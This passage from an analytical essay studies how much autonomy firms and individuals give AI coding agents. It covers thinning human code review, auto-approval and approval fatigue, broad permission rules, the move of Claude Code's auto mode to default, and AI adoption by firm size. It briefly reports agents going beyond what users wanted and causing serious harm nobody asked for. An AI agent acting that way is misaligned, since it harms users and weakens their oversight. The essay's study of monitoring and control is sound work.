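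The same high performers were more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. This counts against the simple version of the competition argument, in which the firms that push AI hardest check it least. Pushing AI may also create more problems, which firms then have to address.

Most respondents may not have known how their staff handled prompts. Of those who used AI in their own work and gave their rank, 72% were executives or senior managers, who can report whether a rule exists more reliably than whether anybody follows it.

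Evidence from people who work more closely with the code is more mixed. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by the publisher LeadDev. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code, and 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as human-written code. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't keep up. But 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, which is the pressure that the two-firm game assumes.

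### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

A study by He and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence of what happens after such an order. It followed a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code) per person within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

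The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of about 1.5 times. Output rose when each developer began using the tools, and the date of the order made little difference. Heavy users gained far more than light ones.

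Oversight became thinner as output grew:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a human | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the company's total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold. If the shares and the total cover the same months, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The number that a human did review more than doubled (3.1 × 68% ÷ 89%), while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled more changes on average. Late in the study, the company began letting an AI review and approve some changes automatically.

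As the competition argument predicts, a firm set a target for speed, human checks got in the way, and the firm replaced many of them with automated ones. But the expected damage did not show up. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

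Reducing human review is reckless only if the remaining safeguards are too weak for the possible damage. At this company, tests, automated reviewers and the remaining human attention seem to have caught ordinary mistakes about as well as before, which is a good reason not to treat speed or reduced human review as proof of recklessness.

It is weaker evidence about serious accidents. A revert shows that somebody noticed a mistake and could undo it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't change the revert rate, and reverting code can't undo the theft of a password. A disaster that happened once in every million pull requests would probably not have appeared in a study of 196,212. He and his colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, so less prepared firms might do worse.

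The result could still increase the pressure on other firms. A rival that reads it sees that a company doubled its output, cut the share of work that humans review and suffered no visible harm. In the two-firm game, that company is the fast firm that keeps its payoff of 7. Any hidden harm that comes later or falls on someone else will not discourage the rival from copying it.

### How much AI developers let agents do alone

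AI developers probably face the strongest pressure to move fast, and they have the best access to agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. From early 2024 onwards, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a human other than the author stayed at about 80% for those without signs of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI.

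This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. The review rate fell lowest, to below 30%, among a group the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But that group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI-written pull requests. So about 30 of the 50 percentage points by which they trail everyone else predate the agents. Some of these people may have been working with little review for years, and agents let them produce much more.

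In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI was automating some components of AI research but that humans remained involved. It found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. So agents had not taken over the research, although the company's leaders were reportedly demanding more use of them.

Human involvement may mean that the agents could not yet do the work alone, rather than that people were being cautious. If so, people would become less involved as the agents improved, without anybody deciding to take more risk. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI that fit this explanation. The company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Being "involved" could also mean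 anything from close supervision to a single instruction at the start.

Google DeepMind's position may already be changing. In an interview on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said humans would keep oversight of the process, a pledge that is easiest to keep while human involvement doesn't slow development much.

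These companies can also afford to delegate on a scale that hobbyists can't. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day to run. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. A hobbyist can turn off every approval prompt for free but can't afford to keep hundreds of agents working all day. Well-funded firms may therefore delegate more work in total, even if they are more careful with each task.

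There is little evidence about startups, where the competition argument should apply most strongly. He and colleagues studied a company with several hundred engineers and developers. Tinkoff and colleagues divide organisations at $1 billion in annual revenue, which puts a ten-person startup in the same group as a manufacturer with sales of $900 million. The 179 AI developers probably include some startups, but public code doesn't show what customer data or live systems their agents can reach. A proper test would compare permission settings and accidents at venture-funded startups with those at other firms of the same size. Without one, the claim that investors' money makes startups reckless is only inferred from their incentives.

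## The case that experience and product settings matter more than size

The arguments about small users and about competition both start from what a principal stands to lose or gain. A third view is that how much freedom someone gives an agent depends little on their size and more on how long they have used agents, how complex the task is, and the product's default settings. A retired programmer at home and an engineer at a bank who install the same agent on the same day will see the same approval prompts, and both will get tired of them.

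If this view is right, small users have about the same reckless rate as anyone else, even if their head-count share is large.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code and also makes money from it.

### Experience, complexity and auto-approval

The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on Anthropic's API they could see only individual actions, or tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Other companies use the API to build the same models into their own products.

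Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as a sign that people slowly come to trust the agent. But Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, so some users may have wanted more freedom from the start and taken a while to change the settings.

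The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months, averaging roughly five a day, including weekends. A keen hobbyist could manage that, but the pace seems more typical of someone who programs for a living. If so, the group that auto-approved most contained more professionals than the group that auto-approved least, whereas the reassurance depends on the opposite being true.

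This also means the study may partly compare different people rather than the same people over time. If people who dislike approval prompts use the product more, auto-approval would be more common among heavy users even if nobody ever changed a setting.

Users also supervise complex tasks less closely. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, showed some human involvement. For complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), the figure was 67%. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. The same may be true of well-funded users, who can better afford the computing.

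The study mentions hobbyists only once, when it discusses the longest turns (a turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but if better models were the only cause, we would expect jumps at each new release. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. This is a guess, and the number of users doubled in the same weeks, which could also explain the change. If it is right, it suggests that the same people give agents more freedom in hobby projects than at work.

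### Carelessness or a change in supervision

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

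The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they don't show whether the same sessions had both auto-approval and interruptions. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, they interrupt 9% of turns overall (0.6 × 15%), even though nobody is supervising the auto-approved sessions.

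Most interruptions also seem intended to get the job done rather than to prevent damage. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes one second, so this kind of supervision works best when people can undo what the agent did, as they usually can with edits to code. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls on the API appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take about eight such actions daily.

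Some evidence suggests that stepping in less can be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Giving an agent more freedom as it becomes more reliable is not reckless, but a higher success rate doesn't prove that the extra freedom was safe, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way.

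Anthropic also estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Claude assigned these labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement, including the 87% and 67%, are upper limits. But Claude also could not detect safeguards outside the text it was given, such as a later review by the customer's staff.

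The API figures also count tool calls, not customers, so a few heavy users can dominate them. Many small customers could have had no safeguards at all without changing the 80% figure much.

The study covers a single provider over a few months and does not divide users by size or resources. It therefore shows that experience and complexity go together with freedom, but not that they matter more than size. Suppose that new users auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%, whether they work for firms or are hobbyists. If experienced users account for 70% of firms' sessions but only 20% of hobbyists', firms will auto-approve 34% of their sessions and hobbyists 24%. Comparing only those two rates would suggest that working for a firm makes people less careful, even though size has no effect in this example. Differences in experience could also hide a real effect of size.

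### Skilled users and long tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. This is different from experience with the product, since a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Users who seemed to understand the task best let the agent do the most between messages, with each prompt setting off about 12 actions in expert sessions, compared with about 5 in novice sessions.

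The difference shrank when Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each step up the scale then went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Experts also tend to give more precise instructions, and a precise request for a large piece of work will set off more actions, so the extra actions don't show that experts were less cautious.

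The same study found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts are mostly about how to do the work, such as whether to run a particular command, which may be one reason people find them tiresome.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses records of Claude Code use at companies. It counts a turn as having low supervision if a human was active for at most 30% of the time. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Loose supervision of long tasks is therefore not limited to hobbyists.

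Part of this pattern follows from how Jellyfish Research defines a turn. A turn ends when the human next steps in, so it can last an hour only if the human leaves the agent alone. Some agents were just waiting, including one that ran for over three hours until an automated build-and-test process finished. But in long turns with low supervision, agents added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code. At ten lines a minute, a person would need almost 20 hours to read that much.

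### Permission rules in public settings files

When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to stop asking about them. If the user accepts, it adds a rule to a settings file. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories and counted what they allowed Claude Code to do without asking.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
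| Search for files with a command that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to an online repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| Run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. Some permissions are also broader than they look. A Python program can delete files, so a user who wants to approve deletions but allows any Python program to run has in effect given up that control.

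These broad rules come partly from the product's design. Claude Code may suggest a rule that covers a command with any arguments, because a rule for one exact command would hardly reduce the number of prompts. A user who is tired of approving one script can therefore end up allowing every script.

The title of UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates the data. UpGuard counted files, and one developer can have a file in each of many projects. Permission to delete files without asking is also narrower than unrestricted access to a computer. UpGuard sells software for finding risks like these, so it benefits from alarming figures.

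UpGuard's sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these settings files out of shared repositories. Those who shared theirs may be less experienced than other users, or they may have seen no reason to hide a file with no passwords in it.

Public files don't show whether a user is a hobbyist or an employee, either. A public repository may belong to a student, a volunteer or an engineer publishing an employer's code, and many people use one account for all their projects. Companies' private repositories aren't in the sample. Some files included the name of the user's employer in a folder path, which researchers could use to try to sort part of the sample, but UpGuard published no such breakdown.

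UpGuard points out that a permission a user grants in a personal project can let the agent change any other repository that user can access, including an employer's. Even a perfect division of the repositories would therefore not show who was exposed.

No academic study appears to have compared agent settings by type of repository owner. The closest research examines what developers write, without separating them by type. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public instruction files, which tell Claude Code in ordinary English how to behave. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules that Yan's method found matched a built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block a specific command, but it has no built-in way to enforce a rule against putting customers' secrets in logs, so compliance depends on the model's judgement.

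Yan took the files from a limited set of search results, so the percentages may not hold for other projects. But the study suggests another reason UpGuard found so few rules forbidding anything. Some developers may have written their restrictions in the instruction file without realising that nothing would enforce them. They would look careless in a count of settings, although they had thought about the risk.

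### Approval fatigue

People who see too many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Auto-approval was a factor in 80 of them, and prompts with too little information were a factor in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

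*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. The same could be true of the rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% in the February study. Experienced users may trust the agent more, or they may have tired of the prompts after seeing more of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. If the company measured both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half.

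A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of commands. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for prompts with the 39% rejection rate for plans that the agent presents before starting work. This shows that users do object to some things, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

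Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% combines very different behaviour, from clicking "don't ask again" once for a harmless command to turning off nearly every prompt.

The 25% is the share of sessions started in bypass mode, not the share of users who prefer it. For example, if 10 users each start 30 sessions a week in bypass mode and 90 others each start 10 in other modes, bypass mode accounts for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, but only 10% of users. Neither figure shows how many of these people worked in an isolated environment.

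Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) They also checked whether auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions, would have blocked the same commands. The published totals imply these results:

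| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human review added almost nothing.

The testers had nothing to lose because the code was not their own, so the 13.6% may understate how well people protect their own projects. But the testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

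If ordinary users tire in the same way, the people who use agents all day will be the worst reviewers. An engineer at a large firm may pass the fiftieth prompt in a morning, while a hobbyist who works with an agent for half an hour at a time may never reach it. The firm's money doesn't make the engineer more attentive, although the firm may have other safeguards that limit the damage.

### How auto mode became the default

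Default settings differ between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode by default allows almost everything inside the project folder, the opposite of the default in OpenAI's Codex. Two equally cautious hobbyists can therefore give their agents very different amounts of freedom just by installing different programs.

In Claude Code, the default has also differed between plans. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview, first for Team plans, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. On 7 August, it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual subscriptions and Team plans a week later. Users who had set a different default kept it. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise plans, the API and customers using Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, to give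 their administrators time to review the change.

That difference has since disappeared. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Aleinikov (2026) already described that version in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September.

| Date in 2026 | Default for individual and Team plans | Default for Enterprise, API and cloud customers |
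|---|---|---|
| March | Manual mode | Manual mode |
| From 14 August | Auto mode | Manual mode |
| By 28 September, in the newest version | Auto mode | Auto mode |

A researcher who compared plans in early September would have found that individuals and small teams used auto-approval more than large organisations did. This would have suggested that small users are less careful, even if every user had kept the default. A month later, much of the difference could have disappeared without anyone becoming more or less careful.

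Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do automated runs with no person present. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for their whole organisation, though usage logs don't show how many do. Hobbyists have no administrator to do this for them. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for Pro, Max and Team plans in most Claude apps other than Claude Code. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before it became the default for them.

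Whether the new default, auto mode, makes users safer depends on what they did before. Suppose a quarter of sessions used bypass mode, which catches nothing, and users in the rest reviewed commands as well as the paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous ones. Across all sessions, users would catch about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%), compared with 89% for auto mode. But someone who reads every prompt and would catch 95% is safer in Manual mode.

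In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" from careful manual review. At the time, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review of five commercial agents, identifies another problem: users may have little or no control over the AI reviewer that replaces them.

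Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so auto mode users may have been doing different work. The safety system may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

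Auto mode probably reduces the risk for a user who used to click "yes" to everything, even though a count of auto-approval settings would now rank that user among the less careful.

### Firms that switched early

Several firms had made auto mode their default before Anthropic did so for individuals. Anthropic names four:

- At Adobe, the team that maintains prices and promotions on the company's website in more than 90 countries uses agents to build and check the pages. Engineers review the finished changes.
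- Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode across its research and engineering teams. Some of its agents run experiments overnight.
- Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.
- Garner Health, a health-care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

These users have resources to entrust to an agent. Gusto's experience is the most informative because engineers at an established company were drawn to bypass mode for the same reason as anyone else. Gusto also had the means to respond by changing the default for its staff. Since mid-May, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of the company's sessions.

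Anthropic chose these examples to promote the change, so they don't show how common such policies are. The company also uses auto mode by default for its own staff and says the reviewer has stopped several damaging actions there.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people to let its agents work alone. It reports that people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't, though part of that difference may reflect who chose to adopt it. It also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. In the February study, Anthropic also argued against requiring a human to approve every action. Such a requirement would make its own product slower to use.

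Anthropic designed the experiment, ran the product and benefited from the result. None of this makes the figures false, and some of them are awkward for a company whose product relied on manual approval for so long. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

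## Who uses AI agents most, by size of organisation

The number of reckless principals in a group depends partly on how many of its members use agents. Business surveys can show how common AI is in firms of different sizes, but they provide little information about how carefully firms use it. A bank whose agents draft letters for staff to check and a shop whose agent can spend all the money in its bank account would both count as users.

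### Companies above and below $1 billion in revenue

The clearest figures on agents come from the 2026 McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, which covered 97 countries. It defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Respondents said whether their organisation was experimenting with agents, piloting them or "scaling" them, which means expanding their use beyond isolated trials.

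| Annual revenue | Scaling agents in 2025 | Scaling agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Less than $1 billion | about 22% | 22% |

The 2026 figures come from 595 respondents at large organisations and 1,035 at smaller ones. With samples of that size, sampling error would rarely exceed about 4 percentage points for large organisations or about 3 for smaller ones, so the 18-point gap is almost certainly real.

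The share of large organisations that didn't use agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from organisations that had already been trying them out. Among smaller organisations, 41% still didn't use agents.

An organisation counts as scaling agents if it does so in just one business function, such as IT or marketing. Large organisations are therefore more likely to count, because they tend to have more functions. Across all respondents, no single function had a scaling rate above 12%. If each department had a 5% chance of scaling agents, independently of the others, an organisation with three departments would have a 14% chance of counting, and one with all 11 functions in the survey would have a 43% chance. Real departments copy each other, which would shrink this difference, but the counting rule probably still explains some of the gap between 22% and 40%.

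Many of the "smaller" organisations are large by most people's standards. If a typical firm takes in $250,000 per worker, it needs 4,000 workers to reach the $1 billion line, so a company with 3,000 workers counts as "smaller". The rate among firms with ten employees could therefore be much higher or lower than 22%.

Lack of money doesn't obviously explain why smaller organisations use agents less. About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share was broadly the same across organisation sizes. But a firm that never tried agents because of the price might not say that costs had limited its use.

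Companies that are scaling agents also don't necessarily give them more freedom than companies that are experimenting. A company that gives 5,000 customer-service workers an agent that can only suggest replies is scaling agents, while a five-person company that lets one agent pay its invoices unsupervised might describe itself as experimenting.

### AI use in the US Census Bureau's survey

The best source on very small firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. The figure was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees, 32% for those with 100 to 249, and under 20% for those with four or fewer. Over those months, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

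Use has kept rising since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by a consultancy, gives 24.6% of all firms for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the release of 22 October by firm size:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
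|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |

These figures are averages over six surveys, or about twelve weeks, so they lag behind the latest two-week figure when use is rising. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* puts the rate for the smallest firms at roughly one-fifth, based on data up to 9 August.

The Census question covers AI in general, and most of the uses firms report don't require an agent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by Census researchers, found that workers were most likely to use generative AI for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A chatbot that can't take actions can do all three. The Census figures therefore show which firms use AI, and it is only a reasonable guess that the same firms are ahead in using agents.

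The survey has some weaknesses as a measure of small users. Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded, though that was still about 117,000 businesses during the months Bonney and colleagues studied. It also covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out hobbyists and freelancers who work alone.

Very small firms may not be at the bottom, either. Bonney and colleagues describe the relationship between size and use as J-shaped, meaning that the smallest firms use AI somewhat more than those slightly larger, before use climbs among the big ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, likewise finds more use among the smallest firms than their size alone would predict. (Poleg describes a steady increase with size in the more recent data, so the pattern may have faded.)

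One possible reason is firm age. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found more AI use at younger firms, which also tend to be small. A two-year-old software startup and a family bakery with the same number of employees are in the same size class, but the startup is much more likely to have an agent. An average for firms with ten employees will therefore understate use at startups, the small firms whose access to other companies' systems is most worrying.

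### How the November 2025 wording changed the results

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It then began asking about its use in any business function. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the old question, then jumped to about 18% under the new one. Most of that jump came from the change in the question, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that AI use had nearly doubled within weeks.

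The new question also shows AI use rising more clearly with firm size. Allen reports that under the old wording, firms with 1 to 49, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 employees had similar rates of use. Larger firms are more likely to have separate departments for marketing, personnel and IT, and a firm can answer "yes" to the new question if any of them uses AI. Allen adds that in surveys generally, a larger firm is more likely to qualify for a "yes", even if AI matters less to its business as a whole.

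Reported use also rose unevenly across industries, by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, according to Allen. A comparison of manufacturers with law firms would therefore have given a different result in October 2025 than in December, even if actual use had not changed in either group.

### Counting firms and counting jobs

Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because the largest firms use AI the most and, though few, employ most of the workers.

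This difference can be roughly reproduced by combining Allen's figures on the number and size of US firms with the Census Bureau's rates from spring 2026. The Bureau's overall rate was then 19.8%, which implies about 19.5% for firms with fewer than 100 employees.

| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs | Share of these firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 97.6% | 34.2% | about 19.5% |
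| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

The last column averages 19.8% when weighted by share of firms and about 31% when weighted by share of jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees contribute 0.3 points to the first average (0.9% of firms × 37%) and 21 points to the second (56.2% of jobs × 37%).

About 96% of the firms that use AI have fewer than 100 employees, but about two-thirds of the people who work at AI-using firms work at those with 250 or more. Both figures follow from the same table, and someone could quote the first to argue that AI is mainly a tool of small business or the second to argue the opposite.

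Allen compares the Census figure of 18% with a November 2025 survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which the employment-weighted share of firms using AI was 78%. Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to the surveys' different samples and units of analysis. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

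Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that people filling in the Census form may think only of substantial uses of AI, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency. Executives may also know more about what their firm does, but Allen doubts this is the main reason.

It is therefore safer to compare large and small users within one survey than across surveys. In the Census data, the largest firms use AI about twice as often as the smallest. Comparing the executives' 78% with the Census rate for the smallest firms would give a ratio of nearly four to one, mostly because the two surveys differ.

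Employers may also not know about some AI use. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers used AI although the firm had not formally adopted it. The surveys don't show how many of these workers were running agents, but a firm that has not adopted AI is unlikely to have rules for what its workers' agents may do.

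### Developers, students and executives

Programmers were among the first to use agents widely. In an April 2026 poll by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 59% of respondents said they used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 annual survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

The increase is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because different people answered the two surveys. The share who used no AI technology also rose, from 14% to 21%. Programmers seem unlikely to have been giving up AI while agents spread so quickly, so the April poll may have reached more people who avoid AI.

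The poll didn't report agent use by employer size, but its results by job and industry give some hints:

| Group | Use agents daily |
|---|---|
| Software architects | 52% |
| Senior executives | 50% |
| Full-stack developers | 40% |
| Students | 38% |
| Academic researchers | 28% |
| People in fintech | 55% |
| People in software development | 44% |
| People in banking and financial services | 31% |

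Of the groups in the poll, students come closest to users with little money and no employer. A smaller share of students than executives used agents daily, but 71% of each group used them at least occasionally. The figure was 59% for full-stack developers, who work on both the user interface and the underlying systems of an application.

The poll appears to have included few executives or students. The percentages for how often executives use agents are all close to multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests a group of 14 or perhaps 28 people. The corresponding percentages for students fit a group of 34. With so few people, a 12-point difference in daily use could easily be chance, so the poll doesn't establish whether students or executives use agents more.

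The difference between fintech and banking is larger. Fintech companies sell financial services through software and are typically younger than banks, so the result fits Yotzov and colleagues' finding that younger firms use more AI. But some fintech companies are very large and some banks are small, and the poll doesn't break down either group by size.

As mentioned in the discussion of OpenClaw, 63% of the respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. If that holds for executives too, many of those who use agents every day also watch them closely. But the published figures don't break down supervision by frequency of use, so the daily users could equally be the ones who supervise least.

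Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who gave the size of their organisation, 10.5% worked alone, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and 13.9% worked for organisations with at least 10,000 employees. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are making it easier to work alone.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the percentage of respondents who described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same. If agents had caused many people to leave their jobs and set up alone, that share should have grown too. The jump could instead come from a change in who answered or in how they understood the question about size.

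Among the respondents who used AI, 66% used coding agents, but 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Of all respondents, 7% trusted AI with many tasks that included important work decisions. Most of these developers seem to give agents work they can check before it reaches customers, though a coding agent on a laptop can still damage other things on it.

Stack Overflow publishes each person's survey answers without their names, so it should be possible to calculate how agent use varies with employer size. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) already calculates its own figures from the individual answers. The survey includes 2,213 people who work alone and 2,941 at the largest employers. If about two-thirds of them answered the questions about AI, as seems to have been typical, the margin of error for those working alone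 would be only about 2.5 percentage points.

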